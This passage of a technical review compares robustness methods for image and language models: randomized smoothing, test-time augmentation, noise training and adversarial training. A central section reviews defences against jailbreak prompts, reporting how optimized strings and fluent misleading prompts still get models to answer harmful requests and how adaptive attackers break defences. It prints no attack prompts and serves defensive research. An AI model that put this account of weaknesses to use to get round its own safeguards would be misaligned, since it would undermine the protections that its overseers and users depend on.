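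*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* proves that Gaussian noise alone can't certify any region larger than this ball around the image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on regions of other shapes. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) shapes the noise to match meaningful changes to a picture. On 100 face images, its certified accuracy was 93.0% at one noise level and 92.3% at a higher one, compared with 94.0% and 91.3% for ordinary smoothing, a difference of one image in each case.

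### Larger images

The formula for R doesn't include the number of pixels, so smoothing might seem less useful for larger images. If a picture becomes four times as wide and four times as high, each original pixel becomes 16. Brightening the whole picture by one step then moves it four times as far, so a fixed radius covers a smaller change in brightness.

Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images can also tolerate more noise. Averaging the 16 pixels reduces the standard deviation of their noise by a factor of four, so the defender can make σ four times as large without losing more of the picture. The certified radius then also grows by a factor of four, which cancels the disadvantage.

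This works only when the extra pixels repeat information. If they show fine print or the texture of a bird's feathers, averaging destroys that detail, and the defender has to keep σ low. Noisy copies of a larger image are also further from the original, because the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. The base classifier or denoiser then has to handle inputs that look even less like ordinary pictures.

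### Smoothing for text

Gaussian noise makes no sense for words, but masking them at random supports a similar proof. Suppose a program makes many copies of a text of n words, keeps k randomly chosen words in each and hides the rest. An attacker replaces d words. Any copy in which all the replaced words are hidden is the same as it would have been without the attack, so the attack can affect at most this share of the copies:

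$$\Delta=1-\binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If the leading class had more than ½ + Δ of the votes on the original text, it still has a majority after the attack. (As with images, the program has to estimate that share from a sample.)

For a 50-word film review with five words left visible in each copy, "positive" needs more than 60% of the votes to be safe against one replaced word, 78% against three and 99% against six. No share of the votes is enough to guarantee the result against seven. If the program kept half the words visible, Δ would be 0.5 for a single replacement, so even a unanimous vote would give no guarantee. The model therefore has to classify each copy from a few scattered words for the guarantee to be possible.

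The guarantee can also be too broad. Replacing "good" with "terrible" changes what a review means, yet a certificate against three replacements guarantees that the answer will stay the same. Synonym substitution avoids this by replacing each word with a random choice from a list of words with similar meanings and allowing the attacker to use only words from the same list. If the lists for the old and new words each have five entries and share four of them, one replacement changes at most 20% of the votes, so the leading class needs more than 70%. Three such replacements raise the requirement to 99%. Neither guarantee covers inserted words or a rewritten sentence.

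Rewriting is a realistic threat to systems that detect hate speech or misinformation. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, cite an attack that used look-alike characters to cut a hate-speech detector's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. Their defence uses a language model to reword a post several ways, then averages the detector's probabilities over the original and the rewordings. They prove a lower bound on the chance of a correct answer, and this bound rises with the number of rewordings.

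This guarantee is weaker than a certified radius because it assumes that the rewordings keep the post's meaning and that the detector usually classifies them correctly. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the classifier.

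## Does it protect language models against adversarial prompts?

Combining predictions over perturbed copies of a prompt can stop many attacks that depend on an exact string of characters. It works less well against attacks written in ordinary language, and few tests have involved attackers who knew about the defence.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of apparently meaningless characters that an attacker has optimized to make the model comply. Others use fluent text to put the request in a misleading context. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack works.

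### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that optimized strings are fragile. Changing between 5% and 20% of a string's characters at random usually cut the attack success rate by at least half. Their defence uses this fragility in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, often ten.
2. Perturb a set percentage of the characters in each copy. An insertion adds random characters, a swap replaces characters at scattered positions, and a patch replaces one unbroken run of them.
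3. Run the model on every copy and have a judge, such as a keyword check or another model, label each response as harmful or safe.
4. Return a random response from the majority group, counting a tie as safe.

The program perturbs the whole prompt because it can't detect whether the prompt contains an attack string, or where. Robey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, presents the same method.

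### What the guarantee assumes

Robey and colleagues assume that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. Suppose the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the attack string, and the program swaps M characters. The probability α that one copy neutralizes the attack is then approximately

$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}$$

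This leaves out the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character. The formula printed in *SmoothLLM* mistakenly has M instead of m_S in the first binomial coefficient. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) gives the correct form.

The copies are independent, so the number that neutralize the attack follows a binomial distribution. The defence fails only if fewer than half of them do, so its chance of success is

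$$P(\text{safe})=1-\sum_{j<N/2}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{N-j}\,\alpha^{j}$$

In Robey and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the attack string. Swapping 10% changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If eight changes to the string are enough to break the attack, α is about 0.8, but if it takes ten, α is only about 0.4. The table shows the effect of these values with ten copies.

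| Chance that one copy neutralizes the attack | At least six copies do | At least five do (enough for safety) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| 0.4 | 16.6% | 36.7% |

With α at 0.4, voting is slightly worse than using a single perturbed copy, which would be safe 40% of the time.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that real attacks have no sharp threshold. For optimized strings against Llama 2, they fitted the success rate after k swaps as

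$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

This gives about 4% after six changes and never less than 1.3%. They therefore allow an attack to survive k or more changes with probability up to ε, which multiplies the lower bound on α by 1 − ε. In their example, with k = 6 and ε = 0.05, α is at least 0.93, and the binomial formula gives more than 99% safety with only two copies.

That figure is probably too optimistic, because Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from an average over many attack strings. Suppose 5% of strings survive every perturbation and the rest always fail. The average success rate is 5%, but making more copies can't lower it, because a resistant string succeeds on every copy. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

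Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a more general condition. The defence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

$$\alpha\ge\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\epsilon}$$

They call this bound tight, but for ten copies and 95% safety it requires α to be 0.89, while the exact binomial formula requires only about 0.70. They also assume that α rises at least in proportion to the share of text changed. They justify this with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change but doesn't ensure that it changes at all. The guarantee in the title therefore depends on an unproved assumption about the attack. Cohen and colleagues' certificate for images needs no such assumption.

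### Attack success and the loss on ordinary tasks

The next table gives attack success rates from Robey and colleagues' comparison, which used ten copies of each prompt with 5% of the characters perturbed in each copy. The models tested date from 2023, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

| Model | Optimized strings, no defence | Optimized strings, SmoothLLM | Fluent prompts, no defence | Fluent prompts, SmoothLLM |
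|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 1% | 82% | 47% |
| Llama 2 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

SmoothLLM stopped nearly all attacks that used optimized strings, but about half of the fluent attacks still worked on Vicuna and GPT-4. Fluent attacks work through their meaning, and a model that can understand a harmless question with typos can usually understand a misleading question with typos too.

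The defence also makes ordinary answers worse, because the user receives a response to a damaged copy of the prompt. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, using 20 copies with 5% patches lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. With swaps and ten copies, Llama 2's accuracy fell to 62.1% and Vicuna's to 66.1%. The same settings lowered both models' scores on OpenBookQA, a science quiz, by about ten points, from around 33% to 23%, although Robey and colleagues describe the losses there as small.

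One remedy is to use the copies only to decide whether to answer, and then to base any answer on the original prompt. Robey and colleagues describe a version that returns the original answer if at least one copy produces a safe response. As written, this rule would release the harmful answer for most attacks, so it can't have produced the low attack success rates they report. Lin and colleagues answer the original prompt only if most copies receive an answer, and otherwise return one of the refusals.

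### Paraphrasing and summarizing each copy

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces character noise with seven kinds of rewriting: correcting spelling, changing verb tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. The language model itself rewrites the copies of the prompt, and the vote works as in SmoothLLM. Summarizing can remove the misleading context from a fluent attack, while changing a few letters leaves that context intact.

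A small network can also learn which rewrite suits each prompt. Training rewards the network when the language model refuses an attack or answers an ordinary request correctly. The network learned to prefer summaries and reformatting for attacks, and much smaller changes, to spelling or tense, for ordinary requests.

The table gives results for Vicuna on 50 harmful requests, with attacks built without knowledge of the defence. The last column gives the share of requirements in ordinary instructions, such as writing only in lower case, that the model met.

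| Defence | Optimized strings | Fluent prompts | Refined hand-written prompts | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% |
| Summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% |
| Learned choice of rewrite | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

The learned choice gave the best balance, although Ji and colleagues trained it on the first two kinds of attack and on other prompts from the same instruction benchmark. It also did well on a benchmark outside its training data, where a judge preferred Vicuna's answers to a reference model's 84.4% of the time with the defence and 86.9% without it.

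Paraphrasing also showed that the optimized strings aren't always meaningless to the model. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 of them, 83 became readable instructions. People shown a harmful response and two such paraphrases picked the paraphrase that matched the response 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Lin and colleagues combine both kinds of perturbation. Their program first damages characters or words, then rewrites the result into normal text, much as Salman and colleagues put a denoiser in front of an image classifier. On Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the success rate of optimized strings from 19.4% to 1.0% and of fluent prompts from 32% to 10%. Accuracy on ordinary instructions fell from 61.6% to 58.0%, whereas with SmoothLLM it fell to 31.3%. A newer attack that combines several strategies still succeeded 38% of the time, down from 60%.

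### Adding noise to embeddings

A language model converts each token into an embedding before processing it. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, add noise to these embeddings and leave the characters alone. One version changes only the length of an embedding e:

$$\tilde e=e+z\,\frac{e}{\lVert e\rVert},\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The method aims to preserve the direction of each embedding, which may carry much of its meaning. The model predicts the next token from each of ten noisy copies of the embeddings, and the most common prediction is added to the answer. After 20 tokens, the program returns to the original embeddings to save computation, because a response that starts with a refusal usually continues as one. The method requires no judge.

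The table compares the method with SmoothLLM on Vicuna. The preference score is the share of ordinary answers that a judge preferred to reference answers, adjusted for length. It was 61.5% with no defence and 27.8% with SmoothLLM.

| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Embedding noise | Preference score with embedding noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized strings | 94% | 7% | 9% | 57.7% |
| Fluent prompts | 84.1% | 65.8% | 50% | 60.5% |
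| Written template plus optimized string | 96% | 68% | 44% | 59.2% |

Embedding noise did much less harm to ordinary answers. However, Hase and colleagues chose a different noise setting for each attack, whereas a real defender has to choose one in advance. The strongest noise listed for fluent prompts reduced attack success to 30.4% but also reduced the preference score to 50.3%. The attacks were also ready-made prompts. An attacker with the model's weights could instead optimize a prompt by averaging gradients over the noise, as in expectation over transformation.

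### Attacks through images

An attacker can also alter an image so that a vision-language model complies with a harmful request. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang et al., 2025) adds Gaussian noise to nine copies of the image and keeps the original as a tenth input. It turns the model's ten answers into embeddings, divides them into two clusters and returns the answer nearest the centre of the larger one. This reduced the average attack success rate from 41.4% to 23.5% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 3.5% to 1.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If the attack still works on most of the noisy copies, the larger cluster will contain the harmful answers.

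Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extend the Gaussian certificate to these models. A judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless, which gives the two classes that the theorem needs. If q is the lower bound on the share of answers labelled harmless and the judge errs at rate ε, the bound on the share that really are harmless is

$$p=\frac{q-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}$$

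With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.94. Seferis and colleagues conclude that q itself is a safe bound for any judge with an error rate below one half. This holds only if the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often. If it misses 30% of harmful answers but never flags a harmless one, and it labels 90% of answers harmless, only about 86% actually are. The certificate covers changes to the image but not to the text of the prompt.

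### Attackers who know about the defence

Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. Random character changes have no usable gradient, so the researchers attacked a differentiable substitute and used the resulting strings against the real defence. These worked no better than ordinary attack strings. As with the adaptive test of RITA, this may only mean that the attack was weak.

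Ji and colleagues ran fluent attacks directly against each defended model. On Vicuna without a defence, fluent prompts succeeded 76% of the time and refined hand-written ones 90%. Paraphrasing alone lowered these rates to 64% and 66%, and the learned choice of rewrites lowered them to 34% and 42%. The learned choice therefore cut success rates by a little over half, compared with about three-quarters or more in the earlier test.

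Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with fluent prompts only. With their defence, the attack success rate was 22% on Vicuna and 12% on Qwen2.5, compared with 60% and 28% with SmoothLLM. The attacks used trial-and-error search, and a stronger search might find more weaknesses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes human and automated attackers who adapted to 12 well-known defences of various kinds and fully or substantially broke all of them.

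### Trained refusal and input classifiers

Safety training made a larger difference than SmoothLLM in Robey and colleagues' comparison. Fluent prompts succeeded on 4% of requests to undefended Llama 2 but on 47% of requests to Vicuna with SmoothLLM. Perturbation can restore a refusal that an attack has suppressed, but only if the model learned to refuse such requests in training. Trained defences can also fail against adaptive attacks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a 100% attack success rate against two models trained with the Circuit Breakers defence.

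A simple filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns very low probability, works as well as SmoothLLM against optimized strings and doesn't need perturbed copies of the prompt. Hase and colleagues found that such a filter could detect every optimized string while rejecting less than 1% of ordinary prompts. The filter was little use against fluent attacks. Averaged over four models in Robey and colleagues' comparison, fluent prompts still succeeded 36% of the time with the filter, compared with 21% with SmoothLLM.

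Classifiers trained to recognize harmful content do better on fluent attacks. In Hase and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 55 of 69 successful fluent attacks and 79 of 80 successful optimized strings. The tests also produced false-alarm rates of 50% to 90%, but these come from only 10 to 20 failed attacks of each kind. Those prompts were still harmful requests, so the rates don't show how often the classifier would block an ordinary user.

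Perturbed copies can also strengthen a classifier. For example, Chai and colleagues' detector averages its scores over rewordings. Erase-and-check, another such defence, checks shortened versions of a prompt for harmful content. In Ji and colleagues' first test on Vicuna, it cut the success rate of refined hand-written prompts to 2%, compared with 26% for the learned choice of rewrites. However, the share of ordinary instructions followed fell from 46.8% to 22.9%, and the attack's success rate rose to 60% when it targeted the defended model directly.

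## How does it compare with adversarial training?

Adversarial training is the best-tested defence against adversarial images. It changes the model's weights, so it takes much more work before deployment than test-time augmentation, but each prediction then needs only one run of the model. It usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and it raises accuracy on some corruptions but lowers it on others.

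### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

*Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with this formulation. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is the training. The algorithm in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) alternates between the two in the usual way. With PGD, the gradient attack described earlier, one training step works like this:

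1. Take a batch of labelled images and the model's current weights.
2. Attack the images with PGD, for example for ten steps.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and update the weights once to lower it.

Adversarial training computes new attacks for each batch using the model's current weights, so the model can't memorize one set of attacked pictures. With ten attack steps and one update, each batch requires 11 forward and backward passes, whereas ordinary training requires one. Faster versions use weaker attacks, such as single-step ones.

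If the score is linear, w·x, the worst change of at most ε per pixel lowers it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a smaller absolute sum, as long as they still separate the classes. Averaging over an image and its mirror image can also reduce this sum, without training, which is why it halved the worst drop in the earlier two-pixel example. In a linear model, averaging never increases the sum, but it reduces it only where a pixel's weights for the two orientations have opposite signs.

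### Accuracy under attack

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers. It scores models using AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, and lowers the score if someone finds a stronger attack. According to *Auto-ART*, when AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models, accuracy was often over ten points lower than first reported.

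| Images and model | Limit per pixel value | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues (2018) | 8/255 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, best model | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, best model | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and the accuracy under attack is for AutoAttack alone. The ImageNet model includes MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. On CIFAR-10, a model with the same add-on scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under an attack that approximated the add-on's gradient, so the 62.1% on ImageNet may also be too high. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024.

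RobustBench accepts defences that use randomness only if they come with a proof, because such defences often only make the gradient harder to follow. Most random test-time defences therefore have no entry. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* can still be compared with the adversarially trained models listed there, because it was attacked on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation limit of 8/255, and its accuracy fell below 15%.

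The best CIFAR-10 model needed 300 million synthetic training images, 6,000 times as many as the dataset's own 50,000. Architecture also affects robustness. In *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust ImageNet models, a small vision transformer scored 4.3 points higher under attack than a ResNet-50 of similar size.

Adversarial training protects best against the kind of change used in training. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When scored on the worst result for each image, the models did worse than random guessing.

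### The loss of clean accuracy

Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Where an ordinary model with the same architecture was available, the adversarially trained models lost an average of 7.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, at the limits in the table. The loss on CIFAR-10 was only 4.0 points for models trained against changes with a total length of up to 0.5.

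The best CIFAR-10 model scores only 1.1 points below the ordinary model in the table, but this gap probably understates the loss of clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model is a much larger network trained on far more data, and the best ordinary classifiers score 99.5%. In Robey's thesis, which varied the trade-off within a single method, giving robustness more weight during training raised accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy for both network sizes tested.

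### Errors in noise and errors under attack

Errors in random noise and errors under attack may seem to be separate problems, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that one largely predicts the other. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat, and the model errs on a share μ of copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The nearest error is then at distance

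$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. A 1% error rate under random noise therefore implies that there is a mistake about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy. Random noise rarely crosses the boundary because only its component directly toward the boundary matters, and that component stays small regardless of the number of pixels.

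This is the same expression as the certified radius in randomized smoothing, whose proof also uses a flat boundary. The certified radius is a safe distance for the smoothed classifier, but here the expression estimates how close the original classifier's errors are.

The formula matched most test images well, even though real boundaries aren't exactly flat. For one photograph of a panda, an ImageNet classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies (σ = 0.08) "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong class counted, the attack found an error much closer, at 0.024.

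A second result needs no assumption about the boundary. For any classifier with an error rate μ below one half in Gaussian noise, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With the numbers above, that distance is 0.23. The result applies to noisy images, not clean ones. No model can therefore resist attacks on noisy images unless its error rate in noise is almost zero.

Because of this link, measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise is also a quick check on new defences. Ford and colleagues tested several that attackers had already broken, including random resizing and padding, and none improved that accuracy. But the check can also reject a defence that works. An adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits resisted small attacks but scored only 78.2% in heavy Gaussian noise, against 96.9% for an ordinary one. It had probably learned to treat each pixel as either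 black or white, which violates the assumption that the decision boundary is flat.

### Adversarial training on corrupted images

If the two kinds of error are related, adversarial training should also help with pixel noise. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, using Madry and colleagues' model and one trained on Gaussian noise. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severity levels.

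| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 82.8% | 77.2% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
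| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average of all tested | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

On corrupted images, the adversarially trained model's accuracy drops roughly 6 points from about 87% on clean images, while the ordinary model's drops roughly 19 points from about 95%. The smaller drop is a real gain in robustness by Hendrycks and Dietterich's standard. The adversarially trained model's lower score for brightness mostly reflects its lower accuracy on clean images, but the losses for fog and contrast are much larger. At the highest severity, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 44.2% in fog and from 85.7% to 55.3% at low contrast.

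Croce and colleagues later found the same problem with three other adversarially trained models. On 1,000 pictures with severe fog, these scored 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8%, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary model. They note that adversarial training still helps on average over CIFAR-10-C, and cite an explanation based on spatial frequency. Pixel noise and many attacks mainly alter fine detail, so a model trained to resist them probably relies more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast weaken.

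Unlike adversarial training, test-time augmentation helped with severe fog in Zhang and colleagues' tests. It lowered their overall error on CIFAR-10-C by 2.6 points, while adversarial training lowered Ford and colleagues' error by 4.6 points, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ. Test-time augmentation also improved accuracy on clean images, but it often made results worse on ImageNet-C.

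### Training on noisy images

A simpler option is to add random noise to the training images. This requires no attack, so a training step takes about as much compute as usual. Ford and colleagues found that training with noise also improved resistance to attack, though less than adversarial training did. For an ImageNet classifier trained with noise of σ up to 0.4, accuracy on clean images fell only from 75.9% to 74.2%.

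The protection can be narrow. That classifier scored 57% on images with the most severe Gaussian noise when the testers added the noise directly. It scored 10% on the published ImageNet-C files, which store the noisy images as JPEGs, even though a person can barely see the difference between the two versions.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) help explain such results in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on 512 combinations of nine simple edits and used a network's internal features to measure how closely the edited pictures resembled each corruption. Classifiers tended to make fewer errors on a corruption when their most similar training edit was closer to it, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks like motion blur, and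 training on such pictures helped with that corruption, while colour edits didn't. Training methods designed for robustness did much worse on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in the standard benchmark.

Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, change the schedule instead of the noise. Their program makes five passes through the clean training images, then one pass with noise on every image, and repeats this cycle. Noisy images can produce much larger or smaller weight updates than clean ones, so it rescales each noisy gradient to 40% of the average size from the last clean pass. For small Gaussian noise n, the expected loss is approximately

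$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+n)\big]\approx L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H_x)$$

where H_x contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. The noisy passes therefore penalize a loss that curves sharply upwards around an image, and the clean passes keep the model from forgetting fine detail.

The next table compares each training method with and without the noisy passes. Impulse noise turns random pixels black or white.

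| Classifier and dataset | Noise | Clean error | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian | 25.7% → 24.9% | 52.6% → 47.5% |
| WideResNet trained with AugMix, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian | 25.2% → 24.9% | 36.9% → 35.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Impulse | 25.8% → 25.1% | 89.1% → 87.3% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Gaussian | 20.1% → 19.5% | 69.5% → 66.1% |

Unlike adversarial training, this schedule made all four classifiers slightly more accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100 without AugMix, it cut corruption error by about 10% but clean error by only 3%, so the model became more robust. The improvement also extended to corruptions other than noise. For ResNet-50, however, corruption error fell by 2.0% and clean error by 2.7%, which suggests that the classifier became more accurate overall rather than more robust. Its initial corruption error of 89.1% is also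 much higher than the 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, training with AugMix alone helped far more than the noisy passes did. The comparisons cover corruptions and artistic renderings but not adversarial attacks.

Adding noise inside the network can help it resist attacks. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) measured how an attack shifted the internal signals of a small classifier of clothing images, then retrained its later layers with noise that varied most in the same directions. Under a strong gradient attack with a perturbation limit of 0.10, accuracy was 54%, compared with 26% when the noise was equally strong in every direction. Noise modelled on one gradient attack worked about as well against others, but noise modelled on one natural corruption rarely helped with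 another. Random internal noise can also interfere with an attacker's search, so a better attack might reduce the 54% accuracy.

### Averaging copies with an adversarially trained model

Test-time augmentation can be combined with adversarial training. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) averaged the class scores of existing robust models over an image, its mirror image and several crops. They fixed the crops in advance, so nothing was random and the attacker could compute exact gradients through the whole procedure. They then ran AutoAttack against the averaged scores, which makes this a fairer test than most tests of random defences.

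Averaging raised accuracy under attack for all seven CIFAR-10 models, by 1.3 to 2.7 points at a limit of 8/255. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100 the average gain was 1.3 points. Results for a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, show which copies mattered:

| Inputs averaged | Runs per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 1 | 53.1% |
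| Original and mirror image | 2 | 54.8% |
| Original and four crops | 5 | 53.3% |
| Original, mirror image, three crops and their mirror images | 8 | 55.5% |

The mirror image provided most of the gain and required only one extra run. Pérez and colleagues chose the best set of copies for each model after seeing the results, so the reported gains are probably slightly too high. The two strongest models gained the least. The best model on RobustBench is now about ten points stronger than either, so it may gain even less.

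The perturbed copies have to be of a kind the model was trained on. Averaging in a blurred copy, which the TRADES model hadn't learned to handle, lowered its accuracy under attack by 2.9 to 7.4 points. A similar model trained without crops scored 48.6% on its own and between 41.4% and 47.0% with crops averaged in at test time.

Averaging is a poor substitute for adversarial training. It raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 16.2% to 29.8%, but only with perturbations limited to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit. For a robust ImageNet model attacked at 16/255, it raised accuracy from 4.2% to 6.4%. That model had kept 50.2% accuracy under the 30-step attack supplied with its own code, which is another example of how much testing with a weak attack can overstate a defence's robustness.

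Averaging can also be used with randomized smoothing. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, adding averaging increased the average certified radius by about 10%, and by about 7% when the model also used adversarial training. The guarantee still holds because the theorem allows any base classifier, including one that averages predictions over flips and crops.

### Choosing between the methods

The right choice depends first on whether anyone is likely to attack the model, then on whether you can retrain it. The table compares the methods for image classifiers.

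| | Test-time augmentation | Adversarial training | Training on noise | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects against | Some corruptions; attacks that ignore the defence | Attacks within the training limit; pixel noise and some blur, but not fog or low contrast | Pixel noise and similar corruptions; attacks to a lesser extent | Every change within a certified radius, which is usually small |
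| Retraining | None | Yes, often at several times the usual cost | Yes, at about the usual cost | Training on noise, or an added denoiser |
| Cost per answer | One run per copy, often 8 to 64 | One run | One run | About 100 runs to predict; 10,000 or more to certify |
| Clean accuracy | Often a gain of 1 or 2 points; sometimes a large loss | Average loss of 4 to 14 points | Small loss or small gain | Loss of about 6 to 29 points on ImageNet, depending on σ |
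| Evidence | Many tests on corruptions, with mixed results; weak against adaptive attacks | Strong: years of independent attacks, but no proof | Good for noise; limited for attacks | Proof, at a chosen confidence level |
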